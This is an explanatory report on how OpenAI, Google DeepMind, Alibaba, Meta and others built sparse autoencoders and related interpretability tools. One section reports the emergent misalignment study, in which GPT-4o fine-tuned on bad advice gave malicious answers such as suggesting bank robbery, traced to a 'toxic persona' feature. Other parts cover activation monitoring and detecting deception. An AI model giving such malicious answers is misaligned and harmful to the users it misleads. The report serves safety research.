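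To measure how much information the SAE's 16 million features lost, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The usual measure compares the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The SAE avoided 98.2 per cent of that damage, but zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

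A larger dictionary would capture more but require much more compute. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. The compute for each token also grows with the number of features, so doubling the dictionary multiplies total compute by about three. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. If that trend held, going from 16 million features to 16 billion would take about 90,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expected the trend to break eventually because each feature would get too few examples to learn from, so the compute required would probably be higher still.

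OpenAI released its code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 features, but it did not release GPT-4's weights. So, as with Anthropic's work, outsiders could repeat the method on other models but could not check the main result.

### After Superalignment

OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team by the time the SAE paper appeared. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that they would be reassigned. The paper attributes the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team" and thanks David Farhi for supporting it after the two leaders left. Somebody at OpenAI therefore gave the group enough time to publish, but most of the work must have been done before they left.

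Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Jeff Wu and Steven Bills had also left by August. Along with Saunders, Sutskever and Leike, five of the ten people who wrote the 2023 neuron study had then left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that the number of people working on the safety of future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate covers all such research, not only interpretability. He added that some of those who stayed had joined other teams where they could continue similar projects.

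Several members of OpenAI's interpretability team were still at work in December 2024, when *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, called the team "departed but not forgotten". In April 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared ways of checking a model by reading its activations, known as white-box monitoring. One way was to ask the model a question about the text, such as whether it is harmful, and train a linear probe on the resulting activations. Tillman and Mossing reported that this worked better than either the question or the probe alone, although it needed more compute for each check. Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features also outperformed probes trained on raw activations in most of their tasks.

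### A villain in the activations

Two months later, OpenAI used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had coined the term after finding that training GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

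To find the cause, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and retrained models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after retraining. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features to see whether it would misbehave. Ten features had the strongest effect, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

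The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and other disreputable characters. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. They proposed that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and these characters also behave badly in other situations.

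The feature could also reveal bad training data that ordinary tests missed. It was clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25 per cent of health examples or 75 per cent of code examples were bad. Each level used a separate model, so the experiment did not show that the 5 per cent model would later have become misaligned. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to repair a misaligned model, without any use of interpretability.

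Wang and colleagues wrote that SAEs had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, and that the project had raised their opinion of SAEs. They acknowledged that the problem was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had prompts that triggered it. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them as important.

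*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the main result outside OpenAI, in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that bad training also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model.

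### Networks with most of their connections removed

SAEs are meant to untangle a model after training. In November 2025, a group at OpenAI tried to train models that would be less tangled from the start by restricting the connections between neurons. Anthropic had abandoned an earlier attempt, which focused on making fewer neurons active at once.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. When each neuron has so few connections, the model cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

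The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. A pruning program learned which neurons and other components it could delete without losing too much accuracy, and the remaining components made up the circuit for that task. Deleting a component meant replacing its activation with its average over the training data, so that it carried no information about the particular input.

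In one task the model has to end a piece of text with the right quotation mark. Python accepts single or double marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single mark.
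2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is pruned away, and the model fails when only the circuit is removed. A task about nested lists provided a harder test. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They then found that the complete model did make that mistake.

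On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. But the researchers explained only three of them by hand, and each took about a day. They chose tasks that looked simple, and even then the circuit for tracking a variable's type was only partly understandable.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues concluded that building a leading model this way, or fully explaining one, would be infeasible. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

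To get around the extra compute that sparse models need, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and both models had only four layers. The researchers suggested using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in a larger model.

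OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the project "a very ambitious bet" and compared it with reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. OpenAI wrote that chain of thought was already useful for detecting deception but might stop being reliable. Mechanistic interpretability had been less useful so far but could eventually give a more complete explanation. OpenAI was therefore funding research it did not expect to use soon. It also released the weights of all the sparse models, so outsiders could check these circuits in a way that was not possible for the features of GPT-4 or Claude.

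### A restart and a change of staff

OpenAI's investment was probably continuous from 2023, though it was not continuous from 2021. The author lists of the SAE paper and the monitoring study suggest that work did not stop a second time during the ten months between them, despite the gap in publications.

| Work | Date | Authors or contributors | Of these, authors of the 2023 neuron study |
|---|---|---|---|
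| Neuron explanations | May 2023 | 10 | 10 |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | 11 | 8 |
| SAEs for GPT-4 | June 2024 | 9 | 6 |
| Activation monitoring | April 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Persona features | June 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| Weight-sparse models | November 2025 | 6 | 2 |
| Tracing misaligned answers to SAE features | December 2025 | 2 | 1 |

Dan Mossing contributed to six of these seven projects and commented on a draft of the seventh. Leo Gao led both the GPT-4 study and the work on sparse models. Most of the other authors in 2025 were new, so OpenAI was assigning more people to the subject, not just releasing the old team's remaining work. By the end of the year, it also had an Interpretability team again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledged their collaboration with "the Interpretability team".

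None of this shows the team's budget or headcount, and the team may have been smaller in late 2024 than before or after. It also depended heavily on a few experienced people, whom a competitor could hire. By May 2026, both Mossing and Wu had co-authored an Anthropic paper on natural language autoencoders.

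## What did Google DeepMind build?

Google DeepMind's main contributions to interpretability are Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and its larger successor, Gemma Scope 2. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so outsiders can use these tools to run the kind of experiment they could only read about in the papers on Claude and GPT-4. DeepMind was studying its own networks before Anthropic published any interpretability research, but its later work on SAEs drew heavily on Anthropic's.

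### Chess concepts and multiple-choice answers

In November 2021, a month before Anthropic's first interpretability paper, DeepMind researchers looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned only by playing against itself. Olah's team had thanked the first author, Tom McGrath, in *Zoom In*. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during its training. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

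As a control, they trained the same probes on the raw board position. For many concepts the probes did better on the network's layers, a sign that AlphaZero was computing something close to them. The researchers also found that early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning mostly followed the value of the pieces on each side, and that king safety and mobility became important later. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their probes measured only correlation. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players did not already have, and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

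DeepMind's first large study of circuits in a language model came in July 2023. Researchers had developed the usual methods on small models, including Anthropic's two-layer ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They chose multiple-choice questions because only the large model could answer them by letter. It scored 68 per cent, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, close to chance.

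The researchers' main method was activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on two multiple-choice questions with different correct letters, then copied one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the model's answer moved towards the second question's letter, that component carried information about the answer. They identified 45 components (32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers) that together accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the correct letter.

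Some of these heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the heads found it by its place in the list, such as "third item". This explained the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions, but only part of it when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The methods worked on a large model but did not fully explain even this narrow skill.

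### Nanda's team turns to SAEs

By April 2024 DeepMind had a mechanistic interpretability team under Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. That month the team posted a set of short research notes, "inspired by the Anthropic team's excellent monthly updates". The team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study them scientifically. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) listed interpretability as one of their safety group's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half.

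Several of the notes tested suggestions from Anthropic's informal posts. In January, Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss meant to revive features that never fire. DeepMind's team found that it worked less well than resetting those features. They improved the term until it was competitive, but saw no compelling reason to switch to it. They also tried some of the training changes in Anthropic's February update and adopted only one.

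### Separating detection from strength

The sparsity penalty in an SAE makes every coefficient too small. The team's first major SAE paper corrected this flaw two months before OpenAI's TopK design addressed it.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that the encoder has two jobs. It has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is, and only the first job needs a penalty. Their Gated SAE therefore has two parts:

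$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

The first part, the gate, gives 1 for each feature it detects and 0 for the rest. The second part estimates each feature's strength. The SAE then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which is written $\odot$. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. Both parts use the same feature directions, which keeps the SAE almost as small as a basic one.

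A gate that outputs only 1 or 0 is hard to train because a slight change in its weights usually doesn't change its output. The researchers therefore applied the penalty to the gate's totals before the cut-off, and added a second reconstruction task to keep those totals useful. This raised the compute for each training step by up to 50 per cent, so they gave the basic SAEs 50 per cent more features to make the comparison fair.

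In models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed only about half as many active features as basic SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. Correcting the coefficients of a basic SAE closed only a small part of the gap, so Gated SAEs must also have learned better feature directions. In a blinded test with 342 features, people found the Gated features slightly easier to interpret, but the difference could have been due to chance.

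Rajamanoharan and colleagues took their baseline largely from Anthropic's 2023 paper. But they published in April 2024, a month before Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet. Shah and colleagues knew of no earlier public work that had rigorously tested SAEs on a language model with more than a billion parameters. DeepMind had therefore committed to scaling SAEs before Anthropic showed that they worked on a commercial model. By August, other researchers were using Gated SAEs to study models that play board games (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, 2024).

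### A threshold for each feature

In July 2024 the team published a simpler design, JumpReLU, in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024). It addresses a weakness of ReLU, which treats any positive total as a sign that a feature is present. Suppose the encoder's total for a feature is 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. Lowering the encoder's constant by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct value to 1.5. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, sets totals below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

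| Encoder | Reading when the concept is present | Reading when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0.3 |
| ReLU with the constant lowered by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

A Gated SAE with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so the main advance was in training. The new loss charges for the number of active features, $\lVert f \rVert_0$, and not for their size:

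$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

For a single input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a feature on or off, so the loss does not show which way to move it. Averaged over many inputs, though, the same change switches off a few borderline cases. The researchers worked out how the average loss changes with feature $i$'s threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

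Here $z_i$ is the encoder's total for the feature, $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction worsens when a borderline case is dropped, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of totals at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if dropping borderline cases adds more reconstruction error than the $\lambda$ penalty it removes, and raises it otherwise. The researchers estimated these quantities from totals within a narrow window around each threshold.

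On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs with the same number of active features, and at least as accurately as the TopK SAEs that OpenAI had published the month before. Unlike TopK SAEs, they can use a different number of features for each token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the design "a mild improvement". The design's main weakness was that fewer than 0.06 per cent of features fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

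Anthropic used JumpReLU in its circuit tracing work eight months later. This suggests that ideas also moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, although the function predates both companies' work on SAEs.

### Gemma Scope

DeepMind used JumpReLU to build Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs it released on 31 July 2024. The largest SAEs from Anthropic and OpenAI each covered one layer of a proprietary model. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), and three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, each layer has separate SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. Researchers need SAEs throughout a model to follow a computation from one step to the next.

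*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Most of the SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and the largest have about a million. DeepMind trained several versions of each at different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000.

The project used over 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), put it at about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. The activations for eight billion tokens at one location in the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. Storing all this was cheaper than running Gemma again each time the researchers tried another setting. The data also had to be read back quickly,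 since one SAE could take in more than a gigabyte per second. The engineers built shared servers that read each batch once and sent it to several training runs.

The SAEs have a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use and change them, even commercially, if they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence. An outside researcher can run a prompt through Gemma, pass the activations from any covered layer to the matching SAE, and get a short list of active features. The researcher can then look at other texts that activate each feature, or change a feature's value and see how Gemma's answer changes. People who don't write code can browse features on Neuronpedia.

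DeepMind trained most of the SAEs on the base models, which only predict text. In tests on the chat version of the 9B model, these SAEs harmed its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on that version did, so researchers could use them to study a chatbot too. Shah and colleagues thought Gemma 2 was small enough for academics to run fairly easily and large enough to show interesting behaviour.

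Lieberum and colleagues also published a list of problems for outsiders to work on, including questions whose answers could show that DeepMind's own method did not work. They asked whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all, and whether SAEs help more than fair alternatives with practical tasks, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training.

### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, DeepMind released a second collection, which covers every layer of the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes four standard SAEs at each location, one for each combination of two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. With three locations in each of the 188 layers across the five sizes, that makes 2,256 SAEs, or about 4,500 with the chat versions. Four layers of each model have additional SAEs with up to a million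 features.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and part of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | All five sizes |
| Tools | SAEs, and transcoders for 2B | SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders for all sizes, cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
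| Number of SAEs | Over 400, or over 2,000 with all sparsity levels | About 4,500 in the standard set |
| Parameters in the tools | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Compute | Over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute | Not published |
| Stored data | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

Google DeepMind described *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The release also corrected faults in the first collection. Matryoshka training made small parts of each dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduced cases where a general feature failed to activate because a more specific one had taken over some of its examples. A penalty also removed features that fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

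Several of the new tools came from Anthropic's research. A crosscoder reads several layers together, so that a concept spread across them can appear as one feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind Anthropic's graphs. In these transcoders, each layer's features have a separate set of weights for that layer and every later one. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 18 layers, needs 171 sets, and the 62-layer model would need 1,953. DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, and saved time by starting from SAEs and transcoders it had already trained on single layers.

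McDougall and colleagues generally confirmed Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than separate transcoders for each layer. They then improved both kinds with a skip connection, which passes the MLP's input straight to the output through one learned matrix:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x$$

An MLP's computation is partly a fixed linear transformation, which can be described without features. The skip term handles that part, so the dictionary only has to represent the rest.

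By the time DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its own research had changed direction. The team had reported disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) had presented a new strategy earlier in December. The size of Gemma Scope 2 is therefore a poor guide to the team's priorities at the end of 2025. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described the release as a way to support research outside the company.

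### Who uses the tools

Anthropic, a competitor, relied on Gemma Scope's transcoders for its Circuit Tracer, which is the clearest sign of outside use. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, taught with the 2024 SAEs and planned to replace them with the new ones. In May 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used Gemma Scope 2 to study what happens inside a model during further training on example answers.

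DeepMind says the first collection made possible research on hallucinations, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. That is the company's assessment of its own product, and usage figures are hard to find. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, does not track downloads. The named examples show that people outside Google used the tools for research, but not how many did.

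### Why Google could give them away

Google sells access to Gemini and keeps its weights secret, but it gives away Gemma. An SAE trained on Gemma describes a model that competitors can already download and examine, and anyone with enough compute could have trained a similar SAE. SAEs don't work on models other than the one they were trained on, so a Gemma SAE can't be used on Gemini. Google builds Gemma with research from Gemini, so the two models may well share some features, but nobody can check this without Gemini's weights.

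In 2024 Anthropic had no open-weight model to release SAEs for, and OpenAI released them only for the much older GPT-2 small. The three companies' differences in openness are therefore due in large part to their products. Google could publish complete, usable SAEs without revealing the kind of secret that Anthropic was protecting when it withheld Claude's.

Google's main costs were chips, storage and staff time. A fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used to train GPT-3 is 6 × 10²². An H100 completing 400 trillion operations per second would need about 42,000 hours for that, or $125,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for Anthropic's transcoders. Google used its own chips, and the estimate leaves out storage and salaries, so the true cost was certainly higher, though still small for Google. The second collection used far more storage, but McDougall did most of the work, with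 code that colleagues had written for the first.

Google also stood to gain from the release. DeepMind hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* presented Gemma Scope to developers alongside new Gemma products. When researchers outside Google choose Gemma because these tools exist, Google can learn about its own model from their published work without employing them.

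## Did other developers and open research groups take it up?

University groups, non-profit organisations and individual researchers have also trained SAEs for open models other than Gemma, including models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The companies themselves have done less. Alibaba's Qwen team has the strongest record, with SAEs for seven of its own models, and Meta has published at least one substantial study. It is unclear whether Microsoft, DeepSeek or xAI, the developer of Grok, has an interpretability team.

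### Research on other companies' models

In October 2024, less than three months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released a similar collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The collection, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), has 256 SAEs, eight for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE has about 32,000 or 128,000 features.

Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page hosts later SAEs from Fudan's OpenMOSS team, built for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further to reason. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added the team's circuit-tracing tool, which also covers attention, a gap in Anthropic's original method.

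SAE features also need labels, and nobody can write millions of them by hand. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released free software to label them with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The software uses a language model to write the labels, much as OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. EleutherAI also proposed five new ways of scoring the labels and tested the system on SAEs for two open-weight models.

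Many of these tools reach researchers through Neuronpedia, a site created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data. By October 2026, users could search over 50 million features and other directions, see the texts that activate them, and use them to steer models. Anthropic is one of the site's supporters, although people mostly use the site to study models from Anthropic's competitors.

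SAEs for a new open model no longer have to come from its developer or a large laboratory. Neuronpedia credits one researcher, David Chanin, with SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The company Goodfire built SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to run its own product, Ember, and then open-sourced them, as it explained in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

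Open models also let outsiders test claims about closed ones. According to Neuronpedia, by November 2025 Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen had reproduced OpenAI's "toxic persona" work on GPT-4o in small Llama and Qwen models and published the features.

### Which companies study their own models?

Google had 18 of the 40 models on Neuronpedia in October 2026, and Alibaba had the second most. These counts are a rough guide to outside interest in a company's models, but they are weak evidence about the company's own research.

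| Developer | Interpretability tools it has released | Kind of effort | Its models on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | SAEs for seven Qwen models | A group that has published on SAEs since 2025 | 12 |
| Meta | Transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B | One known study, with an intern as first author | 3 |
| DeepSeek | None listed on Neuronpedia | Unknown | 1 |
| Microsoft | None listed on Neuronpedia | Unknown | 0 |
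| xAI | None listed on Neuronpedia | Unknown | 0 |

Neuronpedia's list of releases is incomplete. It credits nothing to Meta, although Neuronpedia had announced in its newsletter in April 2026 that the Circuit Tracer library supported Meta's transcoders. Microsoft, DeepSeek and xAI could also have published work that isn't on the list, or have interpretability teams that don't publish.

### Qwen-Scope

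Alibaba released its SAEs in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of the seven models with 14 sets of SAEs, 544 in total. They use OpenAI's TopK design and its method for reducing dead features, with 50 or 100 features active per token. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

Alibaba Cloud reported using 0.5 billion tokens of training data, compared with the 40 billion OpenAI used for its largest GPT-4 dictionary. The tokens came from the models' original training data, which outsiders do not have, so they must substitute other text.

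Most of the Qwen-Scope report is about using SAEs to fix faults in a model. One fault is that Qwen sometimes slips into Chinese while answering in English. Deng and colleagues ranked the features active during one such answer, found a strong one for Chinese and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English.

Suppressing a feature every time the model runs is inconvenient, so the researchers also tried to train the habit out. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

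$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_s \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_s\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the training text, $f_s(x)$ is the encoder's total for a Chinese-language feature $s$, and $\alpha_s$ is that feature's average total on text in the language the model should be using. If the average is −1 and the current total is 2, the penalty is 3 times $\lambda$. If the total is at or below the average, the penalty is zero.

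With the larger of two training sets, the method reduced the share of answers containing unwanted Chinese from 0.81 per cent under ordinary training to 0.22 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model. It worked better against stray Korean, which disappeared from the smaller model and nearly disappeared from the larger one. Some scores on general tests rose and others fell.

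Another fault, endless repetition, needed a different approach because the features active when Qwen got stuck in a loop were also active when repetition was appropriate, such as when repeating the options in a multiple-choice question. Penalising those features could have damaged normal answers.

Deng and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour the ones that score well. Endless repetition rarely appears among those answers, so the model gets little practice in avoiding it. The researchers therefore amplified the repetition features in one answer per question to create a deliberately bad example. Repetition then fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models they tested. They had first tried to produce better answers by steering, but steering could not make the model reason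 correctly and sometimes made its writing less fluent.

Alibaba Cloud also advertised a 15-fold gain in the efficiency of training data, a claim that deserves more caution. The figure appears to come from an experiment on teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The researchers looked for safety-related features that existing examples never activated and generated new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary examples gave an accuracy of 77.75 per cent, close to the 78.75 per cent from 120,000 ordinary examples. But 40,000 ordinary examples gave a lower accuracy than 8,000 ordinary ones, so the amount of ordinary data is a poor basis for measuring efficiency. In a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced the 4,000 targeted examples with 4,000 untargeted synthetic ones, and accuracy dropped to 72 per cent. The targeting therefore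 helped, but by less than the 15-fold figure implies.

The Qwen-Scope report names 18 people, and three of the main contributors had already published a study of language features in July 2025. Alibaba has so sustained this work for at least a year, although many of the 18 may have spent most of their time on other things. Qwen-Scope's terms of use are stricter than Gemma Scope's. They prohibit using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research, or to generate content that violates "socialist core values".

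### Meta's test of reasoning errors

Meta's study, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025), used circuit tracing to look for mistakes in a model's chain of thought. The researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then used software by Anthropic's fellows to draw a graph for every step of the model's written reasoning. A classifier learned to tell correct steps from wrong ones using properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

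On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one in about 92 per cent of comparisons, against 76 per cent for the best of the simpler methods. On school mathematics word problems, the figures were 70 and 63 per cent. The classifier is too weak to be a practical alarm on word problems, because catching 95 per cent of the mistakes would have meant also flagging about 80 per cent of the correct steps.

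The patterns that revealed an error differed by type of problem. In some cases the researchers could correct the model's reasoning by changing a single feature, which suggests that the graphs had captured part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs too much computation to be a practical checker.

Zheng Zhao, of the University of Edinburgh, did the work during an internship at Meta, and the other four authors were Meta employees. Meta released the transcoders, so other researchers can build on them. Meta's researchers were using Anthropic's methods within months of their release, though a single project does not establish that Meta has a standing interpretability team.

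### Ai2 publishes its data and Goodfire finds the faults

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can fund interpretability research on the model. They can go further if the developer also publishes the training data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes both for its Olmo models, along with training recipes and versions saved partway through training. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

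Goodfire published *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) in June. Most of its analysis used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers trained on Ai2's data, and its safety tests included two Olmo models. Tom McGrath, who had led DeepMind's study of AlphaZero, was a co-author.

They studied preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one marked as better. Ai2's dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such pairs, too many for anyone to read. A model can learn things from them that the dataset's makers did not intend.

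The researchers ran an SAE on both answers in every pair and sorted the pairs into groups with similar content. They then looked for features that the preferred answers in a group contained unusually often or unusually rarely. For a single feature, a simplified version of the calculation is

$$u_i = c_i - r_i, \qquad \Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i)$$

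For pair $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the feature is active in the preferred answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the same for the rejected answer. $B$ is the group of pairs. Suppose a feature for refusing requests is active in 20 per cent of the preferred answers about crime fiction and 70 per cent of the rejected ones. The average $u_i$ for that group is −0.5. If the average for all other pairs is zero, $\Delta$ is also −0.5, and the researchers would predict that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. They subtract the average for the other pairs because preferred answers may be longer in general and so activate more features of every kind.

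Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58 per cent.

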